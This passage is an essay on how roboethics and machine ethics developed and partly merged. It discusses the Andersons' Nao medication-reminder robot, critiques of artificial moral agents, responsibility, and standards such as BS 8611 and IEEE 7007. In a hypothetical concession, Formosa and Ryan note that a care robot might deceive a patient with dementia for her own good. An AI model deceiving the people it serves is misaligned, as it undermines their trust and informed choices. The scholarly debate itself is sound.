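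The Andersons then applied the method to Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran. Nao brings patients their medicine, reminds them to take it and can email an overseer, normally a doctor, if they refuse. The doctor first enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long it would take for the harm to occur and the benefit to be lost. The robot uses these figures to keep recalculating how far each action would satisfy or violate its three duties. It reminds the patient once its rule ranks reminding above waiting, and it contacts the doctor only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

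A later version of the project had seven duties. Slides on Internet2's website (2017) show the actions' scores at a moment when a reminder is apparently due. The table leaves out three duties on which every action scored zero.

| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind patient | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
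| Engage patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Adding up each row would leave charging, reminding and seeking a task tied at −1, but the learned principle selects reminding. The autonomy column shows the robot's options becoming more intrusive, from a reminder to a warning to a report that bypasses the patient.

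Anderson and Anderson's rule has Nao challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. Unlike in the antibiotic case, the rule makes no exception for a refusal that is fully the patient's own, and the doctor enters nothing about the patient's reasons. If a man refused his medicine on religious grounds, Nao would apparently keep reminding him and then email his doctor, although the same researchers had trained MedEthEx to accept his decision.

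The Roadmap's recommendations would apply to the people responsible for the robot. Because Nao is a humanoid, operators should be able to limit its autonomy, for instance by turning off the emails for a patient who objects to them. A recorder should keep the doctor's figures along with the robot's actions. If a patient became ill after missing a dose, investigators could then find out whether the doctor had underestimated the danger, the rule had produced a bad decision or the robot had never reached the patient. Encryption should protect the record of who refused what.

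The chapters on health care and homes also call for a joint committee with bioethicists and for someone to monitor the mental health of lonely people in automated homes. Bioethicists might well ask whether the patient had agreed to let a robot report on him, since informed consent is among the Roadmap's principles. Monitoring matters if the robot's visits replace a nurse's. These problems could remain even if the robot scored perfectly on all its duties. However, a maker who followed every recommendation would not necessarily know when the robot should stop reminding the patient.

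### Unpredictable machines and human responsibility

Allen and colleagues argued for machine ethics on the grounds that engineers can't foresee everything a machine will do. They wrote that hundreds of engineers contribute to a modern machine and different companies design its parts, so there may be nobody who fully understands how it will respond to something new. They welcomed efforts to make engineers aware of the values they build in, but thought that this couldn't solve the problem and that the machine itself had to assess its options.

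Wallach made the same point in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, arguing that designers can build in the right responses as long as they can predict every situation a machine will meet, but that once they can't, the machine needs to weigh moral considerations for itself. Anderson and Anderson added that forbidding robots to do anything ethically risky would deprive people of useful help.

The Roadmap proposed dealing with unpredictable robots by letting operators limit the robots' autonomy. This works if someone has time to intervene and the machine can safely stop, as when a nurse overrules a reminder robot. It doesn't work for a train two seconds from a collision, because nobody can take over in time.

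Danielson pointed out that engineers can sometimes remove the dilemma. A lift is a driverless vehicle, but it never faces a trolley problem because the shaft keeps people out of its path. He also objected that Wallach and Allen treated programs that collect personal data as no less urgent than an electricity grid, although a company has plenty of time to have a person check what such a program does. Unpredictability is therefore a good argument for moral software in machines that must act fast in places nobody can close off, but a weaker one elsewhere.

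Moral software may also be unpredictable. The Andersons' program partly addresses this by producing an explicit rule that people can read before installing it and that the robot can cite to explain itself. But people can still overlook cases where a readable rule gives a bad answer, as Nao's rule seems to do with religious refusals. Allen and colleagues conceded that if machines turned out to have clear moral limits, people should rely on them less and intervene more.

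Veruggio gave his fullest reply in March 2011, when he edited a special issue of the *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* with Jorge Solis and Machiel Van der Loos. In their introduction, the three editors accepted that designers might build a code of conduct into robots but argued that the guidelines for what is acceptable come from roboethics. They also held the people who create robots morally responsible for what the robots do.

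The reminder robot supports the point about guidelines, since ethicists supplied the right answers and the Andersons chose which duties to count. It is harder to say who would be responsible if Nao harmed a patient. Those who could be held responsible include the Andersons, the ethicists whose judgements they used, the staff of Aldebaran and the doctor who entered the figures. The three editors do not explain how to divide the blame among these people.

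Machine ethicists mostly agreed that nobody should blame the robot. Allen and colleagues compared a machine that ignorantly causes harm to a toaster that catches fire, which is not to blame, though its designers might be. They wanted moral software because finding a machine blameless does not protect the people it might hurt. Moor suggested that people could repair or reprogram a robot that misbehaved. This would help future patients, but it would not compensate anyone the robot had already harmed.

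The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Keith Miller objected to calling computer systems moral agents. They argued that the systems remain tied to the people who design and use them, and that the term gives those people an excuse to avoid responsibility. Asaro (2006) had already warned in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* that people who assigned moral agency to robots too early might avoid responsibility for what they did through the robots.

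Wallach and Allen answered by treating accountability as a separate problem. They agreed that it was important but wrote that such questions "do not provide obvious solutions to the primary technological challenge", which was to build machines that assess their effects on sentient beings and make good decisions. They were right up to a point, since a programmer who knows who is liable still has to work out how a machine should weigh a patient's refusal against the risk of illness.

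Danielson replied that responsibility can still determine what engineers build. Companies that own trucks increasingly install data recorders because the owner's interests may differ from the driver's. Few private cars have them, because the owner is usually the driver and has little wish to collect evidence against himself. His example supports the Roadmap's recommendation of a recorder and suggests that Wallach and Allen separated the two problems too sharply. It doesn't settle whether the word "agent" helps makers escape blame, which probably depends more on courts and employers than on philosophers' definitions.

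### Attempts to order the field

Asaro argues for studying a robot together with the people and institutions around it, and his clearest example is a hospital robot that dispenses drugs. If some drugs ran low in an epidemic, the robot might have to compare patients' needs instead of serving whoever came first. If the hospital builds its existing policy into the robot, the robot enforces the morality of that policy, and the staff can say they are only following the rules. To judge the result, somebody has to examine the policy, the program and the hospital together.

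Asaro also criticized Allen and his co-authors for treating the moral machine as a general-purpose reasoner. He found this too abstract to be a useful starting point and recommended real problems in limited tasks instead. The Andersons' robot fits this advice. The Andersons believed that machines should not decide for themselves where ethicists disagree, and they chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more about it than about other fields.

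Meanwhile, machine ethicists had started using Veruggio's word for their own work. In his editorial for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Wallach lists "Roboethics" with "Machine Ethics", "Friendly AI" and other names for the field that studies how to build moral decision-makers. Veruggio had excluded this subject from the Roadmap. Moor called it "robot ethics" and said he was not committed to any term.

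The Roadmap is inconsistent on this point, so Wallach's usage was not simply careless. Its editors ask whether roboethics is the ethics of robots or of "robotic scientists", but the same list of questions mentions "the need to implement Roboethics in robots", which, read alone, implies that roboethics is a kind of software.

The introduction to the 2011 special issue was partly an attempt to clear up the terminology. Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos distinguished three levels. They reserved "roboethics" for the applied ethics of human beings. They used "robot ethics" or "machine ethics" for the code that designers put into robots, and "robot's ethics" for the morality of a hypothetical free and conscious robot, the only kind of robot that Veruggio would call a moral agent.

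The scheme is clear about responsibility but leaves out the distinction that mattered most to machine ethicists. It puts a cash machine that pays out correctly on the same level as a robot that weighs one duty against another, because both follow a code that designers gave them. For Moor, the cash machine is an implicit ethical agent and the robot is at least an attempt at an explicit one, and the purpose of the field was to move from implicit agents to explicit ones. The special issue gave machine ethics more room than the scheme did. It included an article by Thomas Powers on building machine ethics step by step, and a survey of the ethics of robotics with a short overview of the subject.

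In 2012 Veruggio revised the scheme with the philosopher Keith Abney. They treated "robot ethics" as ambiguous, since it could refer to any of the three levels, whereas the 2011 introduction had used it only for the built-in code. They also accepted that a robot could be described as acting morally or immorally, depending on whether it did what its code required. It might fail to do so because of a mechanical fault, a bug or a programmer's lack of foresight, but it would be unaware of its own morality and would not be responsible.

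This brought Veruggio closer to the way machine ethicists talked, but it makes the choice of code more important. If the reminder robot reports a religious patient to his doctor as its rule requires, it has acted morally in this sense, and any objection has to go to the people who wrote the rule.

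## How far the two communities merged, 2012–2026

In *ロボット開発をめぐる二つの倫理学* ("Two Ethics of Robot Development"), Shinpei Okamoto (2013), a doctoral student at Hiroshima University, argued that the study of robots and ethics was splitting in two. He called one part ethics about robotics and the other robotics about ethics. People in the first studied what weapons, care robots and sex robots might do to society, and drew on just war theory and engineering ethics. People in the second studied how a machine could become a moral agent, and drew on the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. Okamoto traced roboethics to an Italian Senate hearing in 2002, where he says Veruggio first used the word in public, and machine ethics to a 2000 article by Allen, Varner and Zinser. He thought the two had developed independently.

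His main complaint was about machine ethics. He wrote that Wallach and Allen had hardly questioned whether anyone should build artificial moral agents, and had spent most of *Moral Machines* on how to do it. He took part of his answer from Deborah Johnson, who wanted people to see a robot's action as one link in a chain that includes its developer and user. He took the rest from the philosopher Ryan Tonkens, who argued that engineers who install a moral code in a machine must accept that code themselves, because otherwise they are installing norms they don't think desirable. An engineer who wants to build a virtuous robot therefore has to ask whether a virtuous person would build one, and Tonkens thought that a virtuous person would not.

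Okamoto concluded that the engineers and philosophers who build moral machines need an ethics of their own, one that asks whether to build such machines at all and what norms should govern the work. Since these are questions about human conduct, machine ethics would then fall within robot ethics. This is close to Veruggio's view that the guidelines for a robot's built-in code come from roboethics. Okamoto offered only an outline and proposed no norms. Tonkens's conclusion also poses a problem for uniting the fields this way, because people who took the new ethics seriously might decide that nobody should do machine ethics.

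### Shared books and a renamed committee

Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and George Bekey's collection *Robot Ethics* (2012) already showed some evidence of merging, with authors from both communities. It included a chapter by Veruggio and Abney and another by Allen and Wallach, who asked whether moral machines were a contradiction in terms or an abdication of human responsibility. Okamoto grouped the book's subjects as design and programming, war, law, sex work, and care, so the programming of moral robots was one topic among several.

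The IEEE committee that had grown out of Sanremo also changed its name. In 2011, the IEEE RAS Technical Committee on Roboethics still used "roboethics" in Veruggio's sense in its call for papers for the *Fourth Workshop on Roboethics* in Shanghai. The call listed "Robot Ethics", meaning algorithms for moral behaviour, as one of ten suggested topics. By December 2013, the whole committee was called "Robot Ethics" and, according to IEEE RAS, was in its third generation. Matthias Scheutz, a co-chair with Veruggio and Solis in 2011, introduced the renamed committee to the society's members.

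The committee's interests had changed along with its name. In *What Is Robot Ethics?*, Scheutz (2013) called both for research on how robots affect people and for robots that use techniques from machine ethics to rule out impermissible actions. In his main example, a robot is caring for an elderly person who is in agonizing pain and asks for medication, but the robot must first consult a human supervisor and can't reach one. Scheutz asks what the robot should do, and whether such robots should be able to override rules or have moral emotions such as empathy. A roboethicist in Veruggio's sense would also ask why the service was designed so that a patient's pain relief depends on one person answering a call.

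*Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* (Wallach and Asaro, 2017) collects 35 papers from both traditions. Veruggio and Operto's 2006 article opens the part on robot ethics, and Moor's article on the nature of machine ethics opens the part on machine ethics. The editors wrote in the introduction that "there is no firm distinction between robot ethics and machine ethics", although they sorted the papers under those two headings. Some of the placements support this claim. For example, a paper by Bertram Malle and Scheutz on moral competence in social robots is in the robot ethics part, though it is about what the robot itself can do.

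In *From machine ethics to computational ethics* (2020), Segun quoted the editors' sentence and argued for separating the fields again. He assigned the design of robots, their rights and their relations with people to robot ethics, and the moral capacities of machines to machine ethics. He proposed a further name, "computational ethics", for embedding ethics in software. He also treated "roboethics" as a synonym for robot ethics and included robots' rights in it, which Veruggio, who coined the word, had deliberately left out of the Roadmap.

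### The case against artificial moral agents

The two communities were now reading each other's work, though machine ethicists had rarely read roboethics before 2012. They still disagreed about what to build. Aimee van Wynsberghe, whose work on care robots is in the robot ethics part of the anthology, and her colleague Scott Robbins made the most systematic attack on machine ethics. Their paper *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) examined the reasons machine ethicists had given for their work and rejected all of them.

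In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight researchers, including the Andersons and the roboticist Alan Winfield, replied separately and often disagreed with one another. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* offered a more unified defence, arguing that some machines should be moral agents in some settings.

Machine ethicists had said that robots would inevitably need moral reasoning as they moved into places such as hospitals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answered that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. Nobody expects a therapy dog to reason about ethics, for example. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, only advises the operator, who makes the decision. They added that if every device capable of harm needed moral reasoning, so would an internet-connected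 kettle, since hackers might use it to get at people's data.

Winfield agreed that machines with explicit moral reasoning were not inevitable. The Andersons said they had meant only that autonomous machines were coming and would do things that matter ethically. The philosopher Fabio Fossa gave a better reply, arguing that Corti is a poor counterexample because it isn't autonomous. If someone automated the whole emergency service, the software would take over whatever moral judgement the operators had exercised, whether or not its designers had thought about it. On this account, the need for moral software depends on a human decision to automate, so questions of roboethics come before those of machine ethics. But Fossa thought it naive to expect people to make that decision on purely moral grounds.

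Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that engineers who want to prevent harm should build robots that are safe and call them "safe" rather than "moral", because the word "moral" invites people to believe that a robot cares about them. They pointed out that manufacturers make lawnmowers safe with guards and lift doors safe with sensors. Fossa replied with the case of a physically weak patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating. Her robot carer keeps feeding her without injuring her, so it is safe, but it is arguably wronging her. Formosa and Ryan argued more generally that safety is not enough when a robot could rescue someone by acting, when one person's safety competes with another's, or when safety conflicts with a value such as autonomy.

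These cases show that designers need aims other than safety, but not all of them show that the robot has to reason about ethics. Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, thought that in a limited field such as health care, programmers could usually write rules that go straight from facts to actions. A rule to stop feeding a competent patient who refuses food would deal with Fossa's case. Explicit weighing is more useful when the considerations change by degrees, as they do for the Andersons' reminder robot.

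**Complexity.** The critics proposed dealing with unpredictable machines by restricting where people use them. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but this is harmless because it can only play Go. Robbins later extended this idea to driverless cars, which he would confine to zones with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. His proposal applies Danielson's lift-shaft example to a road network. Formosa and Ryan objected that this would leave people everywhere else exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that a car could still break down in front of another one inside the zone.

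Formosa and Ryan's favourite example is a driverless car that has to choose whom to hit, with no time to ask a person. Several machine ethicists were unconvinced by this use of the trolley problem. In *Machine Ethics* (2019), Winfield, Michael and colleagues judged that a machine that could reliably perceive such a choice and make it was far beyond the state of the art. They thought the trolley problem should not influence the design of driverless cars. Rosas thought a car facing such a dilemma should follow the law without moral reasoning of its own. That leaves the decision to lawmakers, which seems right for a choice about whose life to risk.

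Van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked whether the public was supposed to trust the algorithm, the designer or the development process. They also found it inconsistent to say that robots need morals because they are unpredictable and then expect people to trust them. The Andersons replied that their robots' rule and the cases behind it were open to inspection. Winfield doubted that moral software would increase trust and noted that nobody had run field trials to test this. He thought it more useful for an elderly person to be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine, and get a plain answer.

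Formosa and Ryan conceded that moral reasoning might reduce trust in machines. People can predict that an ordinary bomb will explode, but not whether a weapon with ethical constraints will. A care robot might also deceive a patient with dementia for her own good. I think the critics' argument is stronger, at least until someone tests it in trials.

To prevent misuse, some machine ethicists wanted robots that could refuse immoral requests. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagined a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car detects the alcohol and won't start. They used the case to show how hard it is to say what counts as misuse. Formosa and Ryan replied that an ordinary breathalyser lock can't respond to her situation, so a machine that could would be an improvement. This is true only if the car can detect that she is in danger. An emergency override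 might help her more and would require no moral reasoning from the car.

Robots don't get tired or angry, and Arkin had argued that robot soldiers might behave better than human ones. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that calling a machine morally better presupposes a standard of moral truth, that emotions may be necessary for good judgement, and that people who let machines decide for them may lose their own moral skills. Formosa and Ryan answered that a driver in an emergency acts on instinct, whereas a computer may have time to take moral considerations into account, and that one can prefer this without believing in objective moral truths. Somebody still has to choose those considerations, however, and a computer that uses the wrong ones is no better than instinct. Formosa and Ryan took the loss of moral skills more seriously and suggested using machines as advisers when there is time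 to deliberate.

The last reason for building moral machines was that it would teach people about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubted this because people don't reason by applying ethical theories, and emotions and irrelevant circumstances influence their judgements. Formosa and Ryan pointed to MedEthEx, from which the Andersons claimed to have extracted a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. Winfield also had a scientific reason for the research. He wanted to know whether a computer could model moral behaviour, and was sceptical about using the results in the real world. The scientific reason probably survives the critique best, since it doesn't require anyone to sell a moral robot.

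Van Wynsberghe and Robbins called for a moratorium on the commercial sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics study the issues. Winfield called this premature, because in 2019 only a few laboratory prototypes existed and commercial development had not begun. But he favoured research in the laboratory and great caution outside it, which is compatible with their proposal. The two sides were also close on responsibility. The Andersons wrote that they wanted a machine's human designers and builders to be blamed for its unethical behaviour, as Veruggio had always insisted.

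### Governing moral machines

Winfield and colleagues came closest to the joint ethics that Okamoto had wanted. Their introduction to a special issue of the *Proceedings of the IEEE* on machine ethics paired the design of ethical machines with governance by people. It still described two branches, and the one on human conduct was by far the larger.

They knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots. In one, a robot guarding a prisoner of war had to decide whether to answer an attack with violence. In another, a robot sat in on conversations between a patient and a health adviser and could warn the adviser that the patient had reacted badly to a medicine before. The Andersons had tested their own system by asking five ethicists whether they agreed with its decisions. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100%, depending on the kind of case. The ethicists disagreed most about whether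 to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the problem MedEthEx had started with.

Winfield and colleagues proposed that designers of ordinary robots assess the ethical risks, redesign the machine to reduce them and include a secure record of its inputs and decisions. For robots that reason about ethics, they also proposed that a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society examine the moral rules, or the cases from which a machine learns them. People would review every ethical decision the machine makes during a probationary period.

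Such a panel might have caught the gap in the reminder robot's rule on religious refusals. The proposal also answers part of Okamoto's complaint, because it gives the builders of moral machines duties of their own. Winfield and colleagues left open whether anyone should build these machines. They listed risks, including that the machines might fail, push aside other people's values or weaken human moral agency. They considered the governance of ordinary robots more urgent, as Veruggio had in 2006.

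They reached it without citing him. They cited a 2017 paper by Winfield and Marina Jirotka for the record of a robot's decisions, which they compared to an aircraft's flight recorder. The Roadmap had recommended a similar device eleven years before that paper, but the idea is obvious enough to engineers that two groups could easily have had it separately.

### From ethics to rules

Most of the formal rules that followed were for people rather than robots. Okamoto mentions an early one, the robot charter that Chiba University in Japan adopted in 2007. In Britain, a workshop organized by two research councils in 2010 drew up five *Principles of Robotics*, which the councils published the next year. The principles state that humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. They also oppose robots designed mainly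 to kill or harm people, except for national security. Veruggio took a stricter position on a licence to kill.

The British standard BS 8611, published in 2016, is a guide for designers that extends engineering risk assessment to ethical hazards such as deception and robot addiction. Winfield and colleagues called ethical risk assessment the cornerstone of ethical governance. Designers who follow the standard change a machine to reduce the risk, but the machine itself doesn't have to reason about ethics.

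In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, with a code of conduct for robotics engineers attached. The resolution treats Asimov's laws as directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. The Roadmap had made almost the same choice by focusing on human beings rather than artificial ethics. The code is less consistent, because it words two of the four principles it borrows from bioethics as things that robots should do, namely act in people's best interests and not harm them. The Parliament also asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. Segun reports that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejected the idea of rights for robots because it would encourage people to pass their responsibilities to machines.

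IEEE 7007, a 2021 standard, comes closer to machine ethics. It gives engineers a formal vocabulary that software can use for concepts such as norms, privacy and accountability. Its audience is still robot designers, but they could use it to represent ethical rules inside a machine.

It is hard to tell how much the Roadmap influenced these rules. A co-chair of one of the committees in the IEEE's ethics initiative wrote in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 2016 post on the robotics website Robohub, that most earlier efforts had been national, with the Roadmap as the "notable exception". This is good evidence that the Roadmap had a reputation among the people drafting standards, but not that they took any particular rule from it.

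A new generation now leads the IEEE committee on robot ethics. IEEE RAS's *Robot Ethics* lists Jim Tørresen of the University of Oslo as corresponding chair, with co-chairs from Japan, Britain and Brazil. The Brazilian co-chair, Edson Prestes, led the group that wrote IEEE 7007. Researchers in the Bristol Robotics Laboratory's research theme, also called *Robot Ethics*, work on machines that make ethical choices. They also sit on the British and international bodies that write rules for designers.
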